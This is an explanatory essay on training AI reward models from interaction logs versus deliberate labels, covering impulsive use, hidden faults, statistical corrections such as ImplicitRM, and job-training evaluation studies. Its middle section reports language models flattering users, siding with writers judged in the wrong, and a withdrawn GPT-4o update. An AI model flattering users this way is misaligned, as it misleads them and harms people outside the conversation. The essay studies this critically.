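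Yet when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it preferred the one made without feedback 38% of the time and the one made with feedback 27% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. In the 205 cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error, the judge chose it just 55% of the time. Benchmarks with AI judges, including those in Liu and colleagues' study, may therefore understate how useful complaints are.

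The model that wrote this feedback had planted the errors itself, so the experiment shows the value of accurate complaints but not how often users make them. On 1,000 real complaints, feedback raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 26% to 53%. But a model judged success, and its agreement with human checkers was weak (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Another model judged that only 48% of real complaints would apply to other people asking the same question. The rest were personal, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan.

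### When more use means less welfare

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models people whose behaviour departs from their own preferences. It introduces the model with the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest wants more or wishes the bowl were out of reach. In the model, a platform designed to make users happy still fails, because it measures their happiness by how much they use it.

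In the model, a user goes through items one at a time, such as posts or videos. The user has a reflective side, whose preferences count as the user's real ones, and an impulsive side. While the reflective side is interested, each item is worth v on average. Each item also costs W, the value of what the user could be doing instead. After each item, the reflective side stays interested with probability q. With probability p, an item also triggers the impulsive side, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The expected session length T and welfare S are

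T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wants, and the second covers those the user consumes on impulse afterwards. If S would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. In the example below, W is 1 and a platform tries three redesigns.

| | v | q | p | Session length T | Welfare S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
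| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Content that interests users for longer | 2 | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Content that is harder to put down | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Content that is spread more thinly | 1.2 | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 1.8 |

All three redesigns lengthen the session from 5 items to 9, but two of them leave users worse off. An A/B test would find the same increase in use for all three. If the platform kept raising p, use would peak just before p passed 5/6, and users would then quit altogether.

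Conversation length, one of the signals Chai Research used, is similarly ambiguous. A long conversation may be enjoyable or compulsive, or the assistant may have taken nine messages to do a job that needed one. In Cider Chat, Nam and colleagues found that conversations with a negative tone averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones.

Some behavioural data can still indicate welfare in this model. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no content is very hard to put down and all of it has similar value, maximising session length comes close to maximising welfare. The user's reflective side also decides whether to visit at all, so return visits reveal more about welfare than session length does. They suggest surveying some users, for instance about how much time they wanted to spend, to find out which kind of content a platform has.

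### Fast and slow choices

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether haste in the training data affects what an algorithm learns. They asked 981 people to pick four films from a list of recommendations by strangers. The researchers randomly assigned the recommenders names that suggested race and gender, so the names carried no information about the films. To vary haste, they gave some participants five minutes and a countdown in milliseconds, and gave others fifteen minutes and told them this was plenty of time.

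Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for unhurried participants. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones, and tested both on the same held-out users. The algorithm trained on rushed choices placed own-group recommendations 2.7 slots higher than others, compared with about one slot for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices.

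This evidence is weaker than it first looks. If the two estimates of human bias are about equally precise, the 1.7-point gap between them could well be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 753 white men, own-group bias was 0.5 points among rushed participants and 0.8 among the others, neither statistically significant. The algorithm trained on rushed choices still showed more bias than the one trained on unrushed choices (3.3 slots against 1.9), but it is hard to attribute that to haste when the rushed participants showed no more bias than the others.

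Agan and colleagues also audited Facebook. They watched 662 American users go through their News Feed and asked them how much they wanted to see each post. News Feed, which learns from quick reactions to posts, ranked posts from friends of another race lower than other posts that users wanted to see equally. The researchers found no such bias in People You May Know, which suggests new friends and learns from choices that users say they make more carefully. They found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims in India. The two algorithms differ in many other ways, so the audit supports the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of speed.

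If the theory is right, more data will not remove the bias. In Agan and colleagues' mathematical model, an algorithm with unlimited data that predicts clicks perfectly still reproduces the bias, because the bias is in the clicks. But the theory is about haste, which is not limited to logged behaviour. Both groups in the film experiment chose at a researcher's request, and logs also record more deliberate choices, such as whether to add a friend on Facebook. An annotator who hurries through hundreds of pairs may be a worse guide to considered preferences than a user who thinks for a minute before acting.

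### Faults that users cannot see

A satisfied user may have received a wrong answer. In an experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people searched for information with a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. On the questions it got wrong, those who trusted chatbots more were less accurate, and some seemed to agree with it whatever it answered. Users can also miss faults in code. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors, including a reversed check that let an installation go ahead only if the user was not an administrator. A user who copied that code would leave a positive signal in the log and might never learn of the fault.

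The best-known evidence that users misjudge AI's help comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers list 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

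That estimate of a slowdown is out of date. METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the original study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and random assignment could not correct for those missing tasks.

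METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson than the slowdown itself. In METR's May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for the change in the value of their work. METR thinks this may be because they had in mind the earlier gap between estimated and measured speedup.

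This evidence also counts against some deliberate judgments. The developers gave their estimate of 20% when asked, after finishing the work, and were still wrong. Estimating how long a task would have taken without AI is harder than comparing two answers, but users can't report a fault they have no way to detect, even when asked to reflect. Running the code, checking the source or timing the work might reveal the fault, and an AI developer can pay expert annotators to do this before they give a label. Most crowd workers don't make such checks when choosing between two answers.

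### Harm to people outside the conversation

Someone who asks an assistant for advice about a quarrel gives only one side of it, and the other person cannot complain to the assistant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models on such requests in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The requests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of these cases.

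The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot that affirmed what the person had done or one that did not. People who talked to the affirming version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The version of the work that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026 included three experiments with 2,405 participants.

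A log would record these conversations as successes. Return visits, which Kleinberg and colleagues model as a considered choice, would also suggest success. So would a label from the user, since the quality ratings in this experiment were themselves judgments given on request. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users, a case in which user reactions played a part.

Labels can take account of people outside the conversation only if someone other than the user gives them, or the instructions tell annotators to consider everyone affected. WildReward's scores for refusals improved when Peng and colleagues overruled users who had complained about a justified refusal. *Constraining Participation* (2024) argues that companies should go further and discuss the purpose of AI systems with the groups those systems affect, because feedback buttons centre on the preferences of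 individual users.

### Deliberate judgments err too

Supporters of logs can reply that real labels fall well short of this ideal. OpenAI's contractors often disagreed, and outsiders also struggle to tell whether a user was satisfied. *How People Use ChatGPT*, Thoughtful Technologist's commentary on a study of ChatGPT conversations, reports a kappa (a measure of agreement) of just 0.13 among human annotators who rated the quality of interactions.

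Annotators also follow instructions that users have never seen, such as OpenAI's request that they reward humility. But these instructions also let annotators account for harms that users ignore. They improve the labels only if the company has chosen a good standard, which neither logs nor labels can establish.

Reward models, most of which learn from labels, are also biased. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared their preferences with human judgments on altered answers. The reward models were miscalibrated by more than 50% on vague and jargon-filled answers, and substantially miscalibrated on long or flattering ones. AI judges had similar faults. The people in this comparison favored such answers less than the models did, so part of the bias comes from training. However, Cheng and colleagues' participants did favor agreement, giving higher ratings to a chatbot that took their side.

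It is also unclear why a person's slower judgment should always take priority over the quicker one. Agan and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain of someone's true preferences, and that people may tell a surveyor what they think the surveyor wants to hear. A person might sincerely ask for blunt criticism but learn more from gentle criticism.

### What unlimited logs would fix

The expected squared error of an average has two parts:

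expected squared error = bias² + variance/n

Here n is the number of observations, and only the second part shrinks as n grows. In the invented example with thumbs, 29% of the 560 ratings were positive, but the true satisfaction rate was 80%. The standard error, which measures the typical error from chance, is about 1.9 percentage points. A hundred times as many ratings would reduce it to 0.19 points, but the bias would still be 51 points.

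| Problem | Would unlimited logs remove it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Few users react | Yes | Reading messages as well as counting thumbs |
| A model misreads feedback at random | Mostly | A better model |
| Users who react are unusual | No | Asking a random sample, or correcting for who reacts |
| Quick behaviour differs from considered choice | No | Giving people time to judge |
| Users cannot see the fault | Only if it shows up later in the log | Tests, experts and measured outcomes |
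| Harm falls on outsiders | No | Judgments by other people, or rules that protect them |

More data averages out misreadings of interaction logs only if the misreadings are random. If a model regularly fails to detect polite complaints, for example, a larger log will contain more undetected complaints.

The claim about scarce feedback is therefore the weakest reason for keeping labels, at least for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The claims about haste, hidden faults and outsiders would hold for a log of any size, because they concern what the signal measures. The bias that arises because users who react are unusual would also persist, but a company could in principle correct for it statistically, without collecting labels, if it knew how likely each kind of user, satisfied or not, was to react to each kind of answer.

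## The view that statistical correction can make logs reliable

Suppose 1,000 users see response A and another 1,000 see response B. A satisfies 80% of its users and B satisfies 60%. Of the users satisfied with A, 5% copy it, compared with 10% of those satisfied with B, perhaps because B contains a table they want to paste into a document. Dissatisfied users copy nothing.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
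| Satisfied users | 800 | 600 |
| Share of satisfied users who copy | 5% | 10% |
| Copies | 40 | 60 |
| Copy rate in the log | 4% | 6% |

A reward model trained on copies will score B above A.

Supporters of statistical correction reply that a developer who knows the two propensities, 5% and 10%, can divide by them to recover the true rates. Search engines have long faced a similar problem, since people click the top result partly because it is at the top. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) lists YouTube, Airbnb and Yandex among the companies that have trained models to separate such effects from an item's relevance.

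These corrections deal with selection bias only, not with haste, hidden faults or harm to outsiders.

### Weighting copies by their rarity

Inverse propensity weighting counts each copy as 1/e satisfied users, where e is the propensity:

estimated satisfaction = (1/n) × Σ Y_i / e_i

Here n is the number of users, and Y_i is 1 if user i copied the response and 0 otherwise. Each copy of A represents 20 satisfied users and each copy of B represents 10, so the estimates are 800 satisfied users per 1,000 for A and 600 for B, and A ranks higher.

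To train a reward model this way, developers put the weights into the classifier's penalty, an approach from Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*. If f_i is the model's estimate of the probability that user i is satisfied, the penalty is

−(1/n) × Σ [ (Y_i/e_i) log f_i + (1 − Y_i/e_i) log(1 − f_i) ]

In this sum, each copy of A counts as 20 satisfied users and −19 dissatisfied ones. The 40 copies therefore contribute 800 satisfied users and −760 dissatisfied ones. The 960 uncopied responses add 960 dissatisfied users, which gives the correct totals of 800 satisfied and 200 dissatisfied.

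The method is less precise than a survey. Asking all 1,000 users whether A satisfied them would give an estimate with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 12 points, because it multiplies every chance fluctuation in the number of copies by 20. Matching the survey's precision would take about 96 times as many logged responses, or about 5,000 times as many if only 0.1% of satisfied users reacted.

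Developers often limit this noise by clipping, which raises any propensity below a chosen floor to that floor. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback*, notes that clipping is widespread in search ranking and introduces bias. With a floor of 8%, the estimate for A falls to 50% while B stays at 60%, so B is again wrongly ranked above A.

Wrong propensities cause the same problem. A developer who assumed 7% for both responses would estimate that A satisfies 57% of users and B 86%. If people also copy bad answers, the developer has to estimate how often they do and subtract those copies before weighting. This correction can be large in web search, where the click rates Oosterhuis took from earlier measurements imply that users click an unwanted result at the top of the page 65% of the time.

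### Adding a prediction as a safeguard

Doubly robust estimation starts with a prediction of how many users are satisfied and uses the weighted data to correct it. Let m be the predicted share, and let T_i be 1 if user i is disposed to copy responses they like. If the log recorded T, the estimate would be

m + (1/n) × Σ (T_i/e) × (Y_i − m)

Suppose satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to be disposed to copy. Then 50 of A's 1,000 users are disposed to copy, and 40 of them like A and copy it. If the propensity is right but the prediction is too low, at 60%, the method expects 30 of the 50 to like A, and the estimate is 0.6 + 20 × (40 − 30)/1,000, or 80%. If the prediction is right but the developer believes the propensity is 10%, the estimate is 0.8 + 10 × (40 − 40)/1,000, again 80%. The method gives the right answer on average if either the prediction or the propensity is right.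 Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, applied it to language models using data in which annotators had read randomly assigned texts, so the probabilities were known.

Copy logs do not record T. Ten people would have copied A if they had liked it, but in the log they look the same as the 950 who would not have copied it anyway. Oosterhuis faced the same difficulty in search, where a log does not show whether a user looked at a result and rejected it or never saw it. The solution was to replace T with its expected value. In the copying example, that gives

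m + (1/n) × Σ (Y_i − e × m)/e

With the right prediction and a propensity of 10%, this estimate is 0.8 + (40 − 80)/100, or only 40%. The safeguard is lost because the prediction, m, cancels out. This leaves the copy rate divided by the propensity, e, the same estimate that inverse propensity weighting gives.

Oosterhuis points out this special case, which arises in search when every item always appears in the same place and clipping has no effect. When positions vary, a good prediction greatly reduces noise. In simulations with five results per page, the new estimator needed fewer than a million logged interactions to perform as well as inverse propensity weighting did with a billion. The new estimator still needed accurate figures for how position affects clicking.

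Thumbs ratings seem better suited to these methods, because the log does show who gave a rating. *CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, weights each piece of feedback by the inverse of the probability that a user would give feedback on that response, and adds a correction for mistaken feedback. But if users disagree about a response, their ratings get the same weight whether they liked it or not. In the earlier thumbs example, multiplying every rating by the same number would leave the positive share at 29%, far below the true 80%. A correct weight would have to depend on the user's satisfaction, which is what the developer is trying to find out.

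### When the company knows its own propensities

A company should be able to obtain the propensity of its own system, meaning the probability that the system showed a given response, because it built the system and can record everything that went into each choice. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025) show in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* how engineers at a company like their employer, the advertising firm Criteo, can lose this advantage through ordinary practice.

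In one simulation, a system chose recommendations for a day using two facts about each user. To simplify the system, its engineers then trained a new model on that day's clicks using only one of those facts. The dropped fact had influenced both what users saw and what they clicked, so it confounded the new model, which chose worse recommendations. The problem disappeared a day later, when the log came from a system that did not use the dropped fact. In an A/B test where both versions trained on a shared log, the problem lasted as long as the test. An assistant that adapts its answers to a user's history could cause the same error in a reward model whose only inputs are the prompt and the response.

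### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

Another body of work treats copied responses as positive examples and all others as unlabelled, because users were also satisfied with some of the responses they didn't copy. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) explains that medical records pose the same problem. A diagnosis of diabetes is good evidence that a patient has the disease, but many people with diabetes have never been diagnosed.

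Most methods assume that every positive example has the same chance c of getting a label. The correction is then a single division:

P(satisfied) = P(copied) / c

This correction cannot fix the reversal between A and B. Across both responses, 100 of 1,400 satisfied users made a copy, so c is 7.1%. The formula gives 56% for A and 84% for B. B still ranks above A because dividing two numbers by the same positive constant doesn't change their order.

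Bekker and Davis let the propensity vary with the recorded facts about a case. If a hospital's protocol determines which patients it tests, an analyst can read the propensities from the protocol and weight by them. Bekker and Davis call the problem "ill-defined" without such knowledge, because a missing label can mean either that the case is probably negative or that positive cases of its kind rarely get labels. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) also states that an analyst who doesn't know how labels arose needs further assumptions.

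### How ImplicitRM works

ImplicitRM, which Wang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tries to learn satisfaction and propensity together from the log. Under the formula given earlier, Y = Y\* × T, every case in the log belongs to one of four groups:

| Group | Satisfied (Y\*) | Disposed to act (T) | Copy in the log (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | 1 |
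| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, which two small networks take as input. One network estimates f, the probability that the user is satisfied, and the other estimates t, the probability that the user is disposed to act. Wang and colleagues assume that satisfaction and disposition to act are independent for a given prompt and response.

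A copied response certainly belongs to the positive and active group. An uncopied one could belong to any of the other three, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each. Leaving out a tiny constant that keeps the computation stable, the probabilities are

positive and passive: f(1 − t) / (1 − ft)

negative and active: (1 − f)t / (1 − ft)

negative and passive: (1 − f)(1 − t) / (1 − ft)

The denominator is the probability that no copy occurs. For response A, with f at 0.8 and t at 0.05, the three probabilities are 79%, 1% and 20%. ImplicitRM therefore treats an uncopied A as having a 79% chance of having satisfied the user, whereas a naive classifier would count the user as dissatisfied.

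Let w be the total probability of the two positive groups and v that of the two active groups. The networks then train on two penalties:

preference: −(1/n) × Σ [ w_i log f_i + (1 − w_i) log(1 − f_i) ]

propensity: −(1/n) × Σ [ v_i log t_i + (1 − v_i) log(1 − t_i) ]

Wang and colleagues derive both from maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that makes the recorded data most probable. Since Y\* and T are hidden, training alternates between computing w and v from the current networks and adjusting the networks to reduce the penalties while w and v are held fixed.

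According to the paper's main theorem, the preference penalty is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, meaning that on average it equals the penalty a developer would calculate if every user's satisfaction were visible. The proof averages w over copied and uncopied cases. For A, w is 1 in 4% of cases and 0.79 in the other 96%, which averages to 0.80, the true share of satisfied users.

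### How ImplicitRM performed

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets with explicit ratings. HelpSteer has ratings of helpfulness, UltraFeedback has overall scores from GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF records the severity of each response's potential harm. They split each set of ratings at the median into good and bad, simulated which good responses would draw a reaction, and trained reward models on the simulated reactions alone. They compared the models' predictions with the original good and bad labels on test data. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

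| R² | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (no reaction counts as bad) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best method using propensities | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Best method for positive and unlabelled data | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, though a few other methods had smaller average absolute errors on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. By default, the networks were built on FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, itself a reward model trained on preference labels, but the gain over the naive method did not depend on it. With LLaMA2-7B in its place, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF was 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the naive method.

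ImplicitRM's advantage over the naive method was largest when few satisfied users reacted. On UltraFeedback, its R² was about 0.65 higher when 10% of good responses drew a reaction, and about 0.10 higher when 90% did. Every method did worse as reactions became rarer. The lowest rate tested was 10%, and volunteered reactions were far rarer than that in the logs from Google and Meta.

The researchers also used the reward models to train assistants. After training with ImplicitRM, Qwen2.5-7B gave safe responses to 93% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, as judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The figure was 84% with the naive reward model and 91% with the best of the other methods tested.

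### Why the log cannot separate preference from propensity

The theorem is correct, but its condition assumes most of what a developer needs to find out. The following argument uses only the equations in Wang and colleagues' paper, but it does not appear there.

The log records whether a copy happened, and under the paper's assumptions the probability of a copy is

P(Y = 1) = f × t

The likelihood of the whole log depends on f and t only through their product. Suppose users copy a response 20% of the time. Perhaps 80% of users are satisfied and 25% of those copy, or perhaps 25% are satisfied and 80% of those copy. Both explanations give a copy rate of 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%, so they fit the log equally well, and a billion more logged responses would not favour either.

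Training cannot reveal the error either. If f is 0.8 and t is 0.25, the probability that an uncopied response satisfied the user is 0.75, and the average of w is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.8. That matches f, so training leaves the preference network unchanged. If f is 0.25 and t is 0.8, the probability is 0.0625 and the average is 0.25, which also matches f. The theorem requires the true group probabilities, but both sets agree with the networks that produced them. Only one set can be true, and nothing in the log identifies it.

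The two networks also have the same inputs and architecture, and swapping them leaves the likelihood unchanged, so nothing in the training objective makes one a model of satisfaction and the other a model of copying. Many other solutions fit equally well, including one that Bekker and Davis warn of, in which the propensity is always 1 and the classifier predicts the label. For A and B, that solution gives satisfaction rates of 4% and 6%, the naive answer that ImplicitRM is meant to correct. Which solution training reaches depends on things like the networks' starting values and when training stops.

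*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves a closely related result for search ranking models in which the probability of a click is an item's relevance multiplied by the probability that the user notices it. If every item in a dataset appears under its own conditions, a model could score every item as perfectly relevant, attribute all differences in clicks to the conditions, and still predict the clicks perfectly. ImplicitRM has much the same problem, because its propensity network takes the full text of each response as input and can in principle give every response its own propensity.

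### Why the simulated tests went well anyway

The simulation left out the problem that makes A and B hard to rank. According to the paper's appendix, users always reacted to good responses and reacted to bad ones half the time. The researchers then randomly hid some of the reactions to good responses to reach the reaction rate they wanted. Reactions from dissatisfied users don't appear in the log, because Y is zero whenever Y\* is zero. The responses with a logged reaction were therefore a random sample of the good responses, so factual answers had no higher propensity than casual chat.

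Under those conditions, a single constant c is enough, and the order of copy rates matches the order of satisfaction rates. This probably explains why the best methods for positive and unlabelled data, which typically assume such a constant, achieved 83% to 86% of ImplicitRM's gain over the naive method. When Wang and colleagues froze the propensity network, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.79 to 0.65. They take this as evidence that propensities vary, but in this simulation propensities varied only between good and bad responses. The drop may also have occurred because the network was frozen at poor values.

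R² also exaggerates how bad the naive method is for ranking. Suppose half of all responses are good and users copy half of the good ones. A naive classifier that learned this perfectly would score good responses at 0.5 and bad ones at 0. It would rank every good response above every bad one, yet its R² would be only 0.5 because it scores the good responses too low. The assistants trained with ImplicitRM are better evidence of an improvement in ranking. Their training algorithm, GRPO, compares responses to the same prompt, so rescaling the scores should make little difference. But their reward models were also trained on reactions with a constant propensity.

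A harder test would make the propensity depend on the type of request or the format of the answer, so that for some types users are more satisfied but copy the answers less often. A test on real logs paired with separate judgments would be harder still, as researchers have found with clicks from the Chinese search engine Baidu.

### What outside information would help

A developer can separate the two factors by varying something that affects copying but not satisfaction. Suppose A's propensity is low because the developer tested it in a version of the app that hides the copy button in a menu, while B appeared in a version with a visible button. The developer could then show A with the visible button to a random group of users. If 8% of them copied it, compared with 6% for B, the developer could conclude that A is the better response without knowing either propensity.

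Chen and colleagues prove when statistical correction works in search. Two conditions, such as positions on the page, are linked if the same item has appeared under both. Relative relevance can be recovered from clicks if and only if every condition is linked to every other, directly or through a chain. If some are not, showing a few well-chosen items under other conditions can link them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar likewise recommend targeted interventions in preference learning because of the limits of observational data.

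The button experiment would fail if people copy B more because it contains a table. The table is part of B, so no change to the app can show how often people would copy B without it. A developer could remove the table, but that might also change how satisfied people are.

Hager and colleagues show that a ranking model can recover the effect of position even if no item ever changes position, provided that items with similar features appear in different positions and the model treats them alike. In their simulations, this worked almost perfectly when the model had the right form. It failed when the model was too simple or lacked features that the original ranking system had used, and the errors grew when that system placed items less randomly. Weighting items by how rarely they appeared in each position removed much of the added error, but not the error from the faulty model. Similar items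 are harder to find when a model uses more features, so the method looks less promising for text.

Another option is to record some of the hidden factors that affect whether a user produces a signal. *Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data* (2023) shows how to train a classifier when separate data identify which cases could have produced a signal. An assistant could record whether a user scrolled to the end of a response, which would rule out some users who never read it. Scrolling data still wouldn't show whether someone who read the response had any use for a copy.

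Assumptions can also replace data. Bekker and Davis consider a condition called local certainty, which requires that every group with its own propensity includes some cases that are certainly positive. If a developer knew that the best factual answers satisfied everyone, and users copied those answers 10% of the time, then the propensity for factual answers would be 10%. But few answers satisfy everyone, and in open-ended chat it is hard to identify those that do. In *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (2022), Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues instead assume that satisfaction and propensity each follow a logistic curve, a specific S-shaped function, with different parameters. They show that a log can then determine both curves. But swapping the curves leaves their product unchanged, so a developer would still need to know which is which. Large neural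 networks are also far too flexible to be confined to such a curve.

The most direct solution is to ask a random sample of users whether they were satisfied. If 400 users of each response all answered, the estimated satisfaction rates would have standard errors of about 2 percentage points, and dividing each response's copy rate by its satisfaction rate would give propensities close to 5% for A and 10% for B. The survey would have to measure each response separately, because an average of 70% fits the true rates of 80% and 60% but also fits 50% for A and 90% for B. The survey would already show whether A or B is better, so their copy rates would add little. The log becomes useful if the same propensities hold for thousands of similar responses that nobody has rated, and checking that requires another random sample.

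## How often observational estimates matched experiments in job training, education and medicine

Statistical corrections for logs depend on assumptions that cannot be tested with the logs alone. Economists, education researchers and medical researchers have used similar corrections for decades, and in well over a hundred cases someone had also run a randomised experiment on the same question. Comparing the two results shows how often the observational estimate came close to the experimental one, and what the successful studies had in common.

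### LaLonde's test

In the mid-1970s, the Manpower Demonstration Research Corporation ran a programme called National Supported Work at ten sites in the United States. It guaranteed a job for 9 to 18 months to people with very poor prospects: women on long-term welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high-school dropouts. They worked in crews of three to five, met often with a counsellor, and then had to find ordinary jobs. The organisers chose participants at random from the qualified applicants, so the earnings of those who missed out showed what the trainees would have earned without the programme.

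In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, LaLonde (1986) used this experiment to test the methods economists relied on when they had no experiment. The male sample had 297 trainees and 425 controls. In 1978, after the programme, the trainees earned $5,976 on average and the controls $5,090, in 1982 dollars. The difference, $886, is the experimental benchmark for men, and the benchmark for women is $851.

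LaLonde then replaced the controls with people from two national surveys, as an evaluator without an experiment would have done. The surveys were the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), with 2,493 men, and the Current Population Survey matched to Social Security records (CPS), with 15,992. These men were older than the trainees and more often married. They also earned much more. In 1975, before the training, the PSID men earned $19,056 on average and the CPS men $13,650, compared with $3,066 for the trainees. LaLonde therefore also tried narrower groups, such as men who had been out of work, and several standard adjustments. The table shows the estimated effect of the programme on men's 1978 earnings.

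| Comparison group | Simple difference | Adjusted for age, schooling and race | Difference in earnings growth since 1975 | Adjusted for all recorded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental controls | $886 | $798 | $847 | $662 |
| PSID, all men | −$15,578 | −$8,067 | $425 | −$1,228 |
| PSID, not working in 1976 | −$4,020 | −$3,482 | $484 | −$792 |
| PSID, not working in 1975 or 1976 | $697 | −$509 | $242 | $397 |
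| CPS, all men | −$8,870 | −$4,416 | $1,714 | −$805 |
| CPS, not working in 1976 | −$4,095 | −$1,675 | $226 | −$319 |
| CPS, not working in 1976 and poor in 1975 | −$1,300 | $224 | −$1,637 | $1,466 |

The choice of method made little difference with the experimental controls, but with the survey groups the estimates ranged from −$15,578 to $1,714. The lowest would mean that the programme reduced each man's earnings by more than twice what the average trainee earned in a year. Adjusting for all the recorded variables narrowed the range, but four of the six estimates still had the wrong sign.

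LaLonde doubted that a careful economist would have chosen to compare earnings growth, even though it looks like the best method in the table, with five of its six estimates positive. The trainees were younger than the survey men, so their earnings would have grown faster even without the programme. Many had also joined after an unusually bad year, so some recovery was likely anyway.

LaLonde's results for women show that a placebo test of the sort described earlier can reject good estimates and pass bad ones. This one compares the two groups' earnings before the training, which the programme could not have changed. One comparison group gave an estimate of $870, only $19 from the benchmark, but it failed the test badly because, after adjustment, its members had earned about $1,500 more than the trainees before the programme began.

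Another comparison group, 118 women from the PSID who had been on welfare in 1975 and out of work in 1976, passed the test but led to wrong estimates. They had earned almost exactly as much as the trainees in 1975, yet every adjustment gave an effect of around $3,000, about three and a half times the benchmark. Their earnings rose by only $665 between 1975 and 1979, while those of the experimental controls rose by $2,942. The controls had all applied for a job programme, so they were probably more ready to work than other women on welfare, and neither survey recorded this readiness.

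### The dispute over propensity scores

Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, argued that economists could get much better estimates from the same data. They thought one year of past earnings was too little, so they kept only the 185 male trainees and 260 controls whose 1974 earnings they could establish. These men had joined the programme early or been unemployed before it, and they gained more from it, so the benchmark for this group was $1,794, about twice LaLonde's.

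Dehejia and Wahba then estimated each man's propensity, the probability that someone with his age, schooling, earnings history and other recorded facts was a trainee rather than a survey respondent. They discarded respondents whose propensity was below the lowest among the trainees and compared trainees with the remaining respondents of similar propensity. This removed thousands of men with steady, well-paid jobs who had no counterpart among the trainees. The resulting estimates were close to the benchmark and changed little when Dehejia and Wahba altered the formula for the propensity. However, they found that the results were sensitive to the assumption that the recorded facts explained who became a trainee.

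Smith and Todd reanalysed the data in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?* (2005) and found little support for matching as a reliable method in general. Their estimates varied a great deal when they changed the variables in the propensity score or the men in the sample. A researcher without an experiment would have no way of knowing which estimate to believe.

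Imbens and Xu recently ran ten methods on these data, including several that use machine learning. They also trimmed the samples so that every remaining trainee had a comparable person in the survey. Trimming reduces precision less than the drop in sample size suggests, because the number of trainees also limits precision. With 185 trainees, a comparison group of 15,922 men gives a standard error only about 30% smaller than a comparison group of 185 would.

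With the CPS men as the comparison group, the simple difference in earnings was −$8,497, but the nine methods that adjusted for recorded facts all gave positive estimates. After trimming, these clustered around the experimental benchmark of $1,911 for the trimmed sample. With the PSID men, the nine adjusted estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420 before trimming. After trimming they were much closer together, but all were negative, while the benchmark for that trimmed sample was $306. Chance could explain this gap, because the standard errors are large. In LaLonde's original male sample, where 1974 earnings were missing, modern methods also gave similar estimates, most of them negative. Agreement between methods shows that they adjusted for the same recorded facts in much the same way, but those facts may not be enough to remove the bias.

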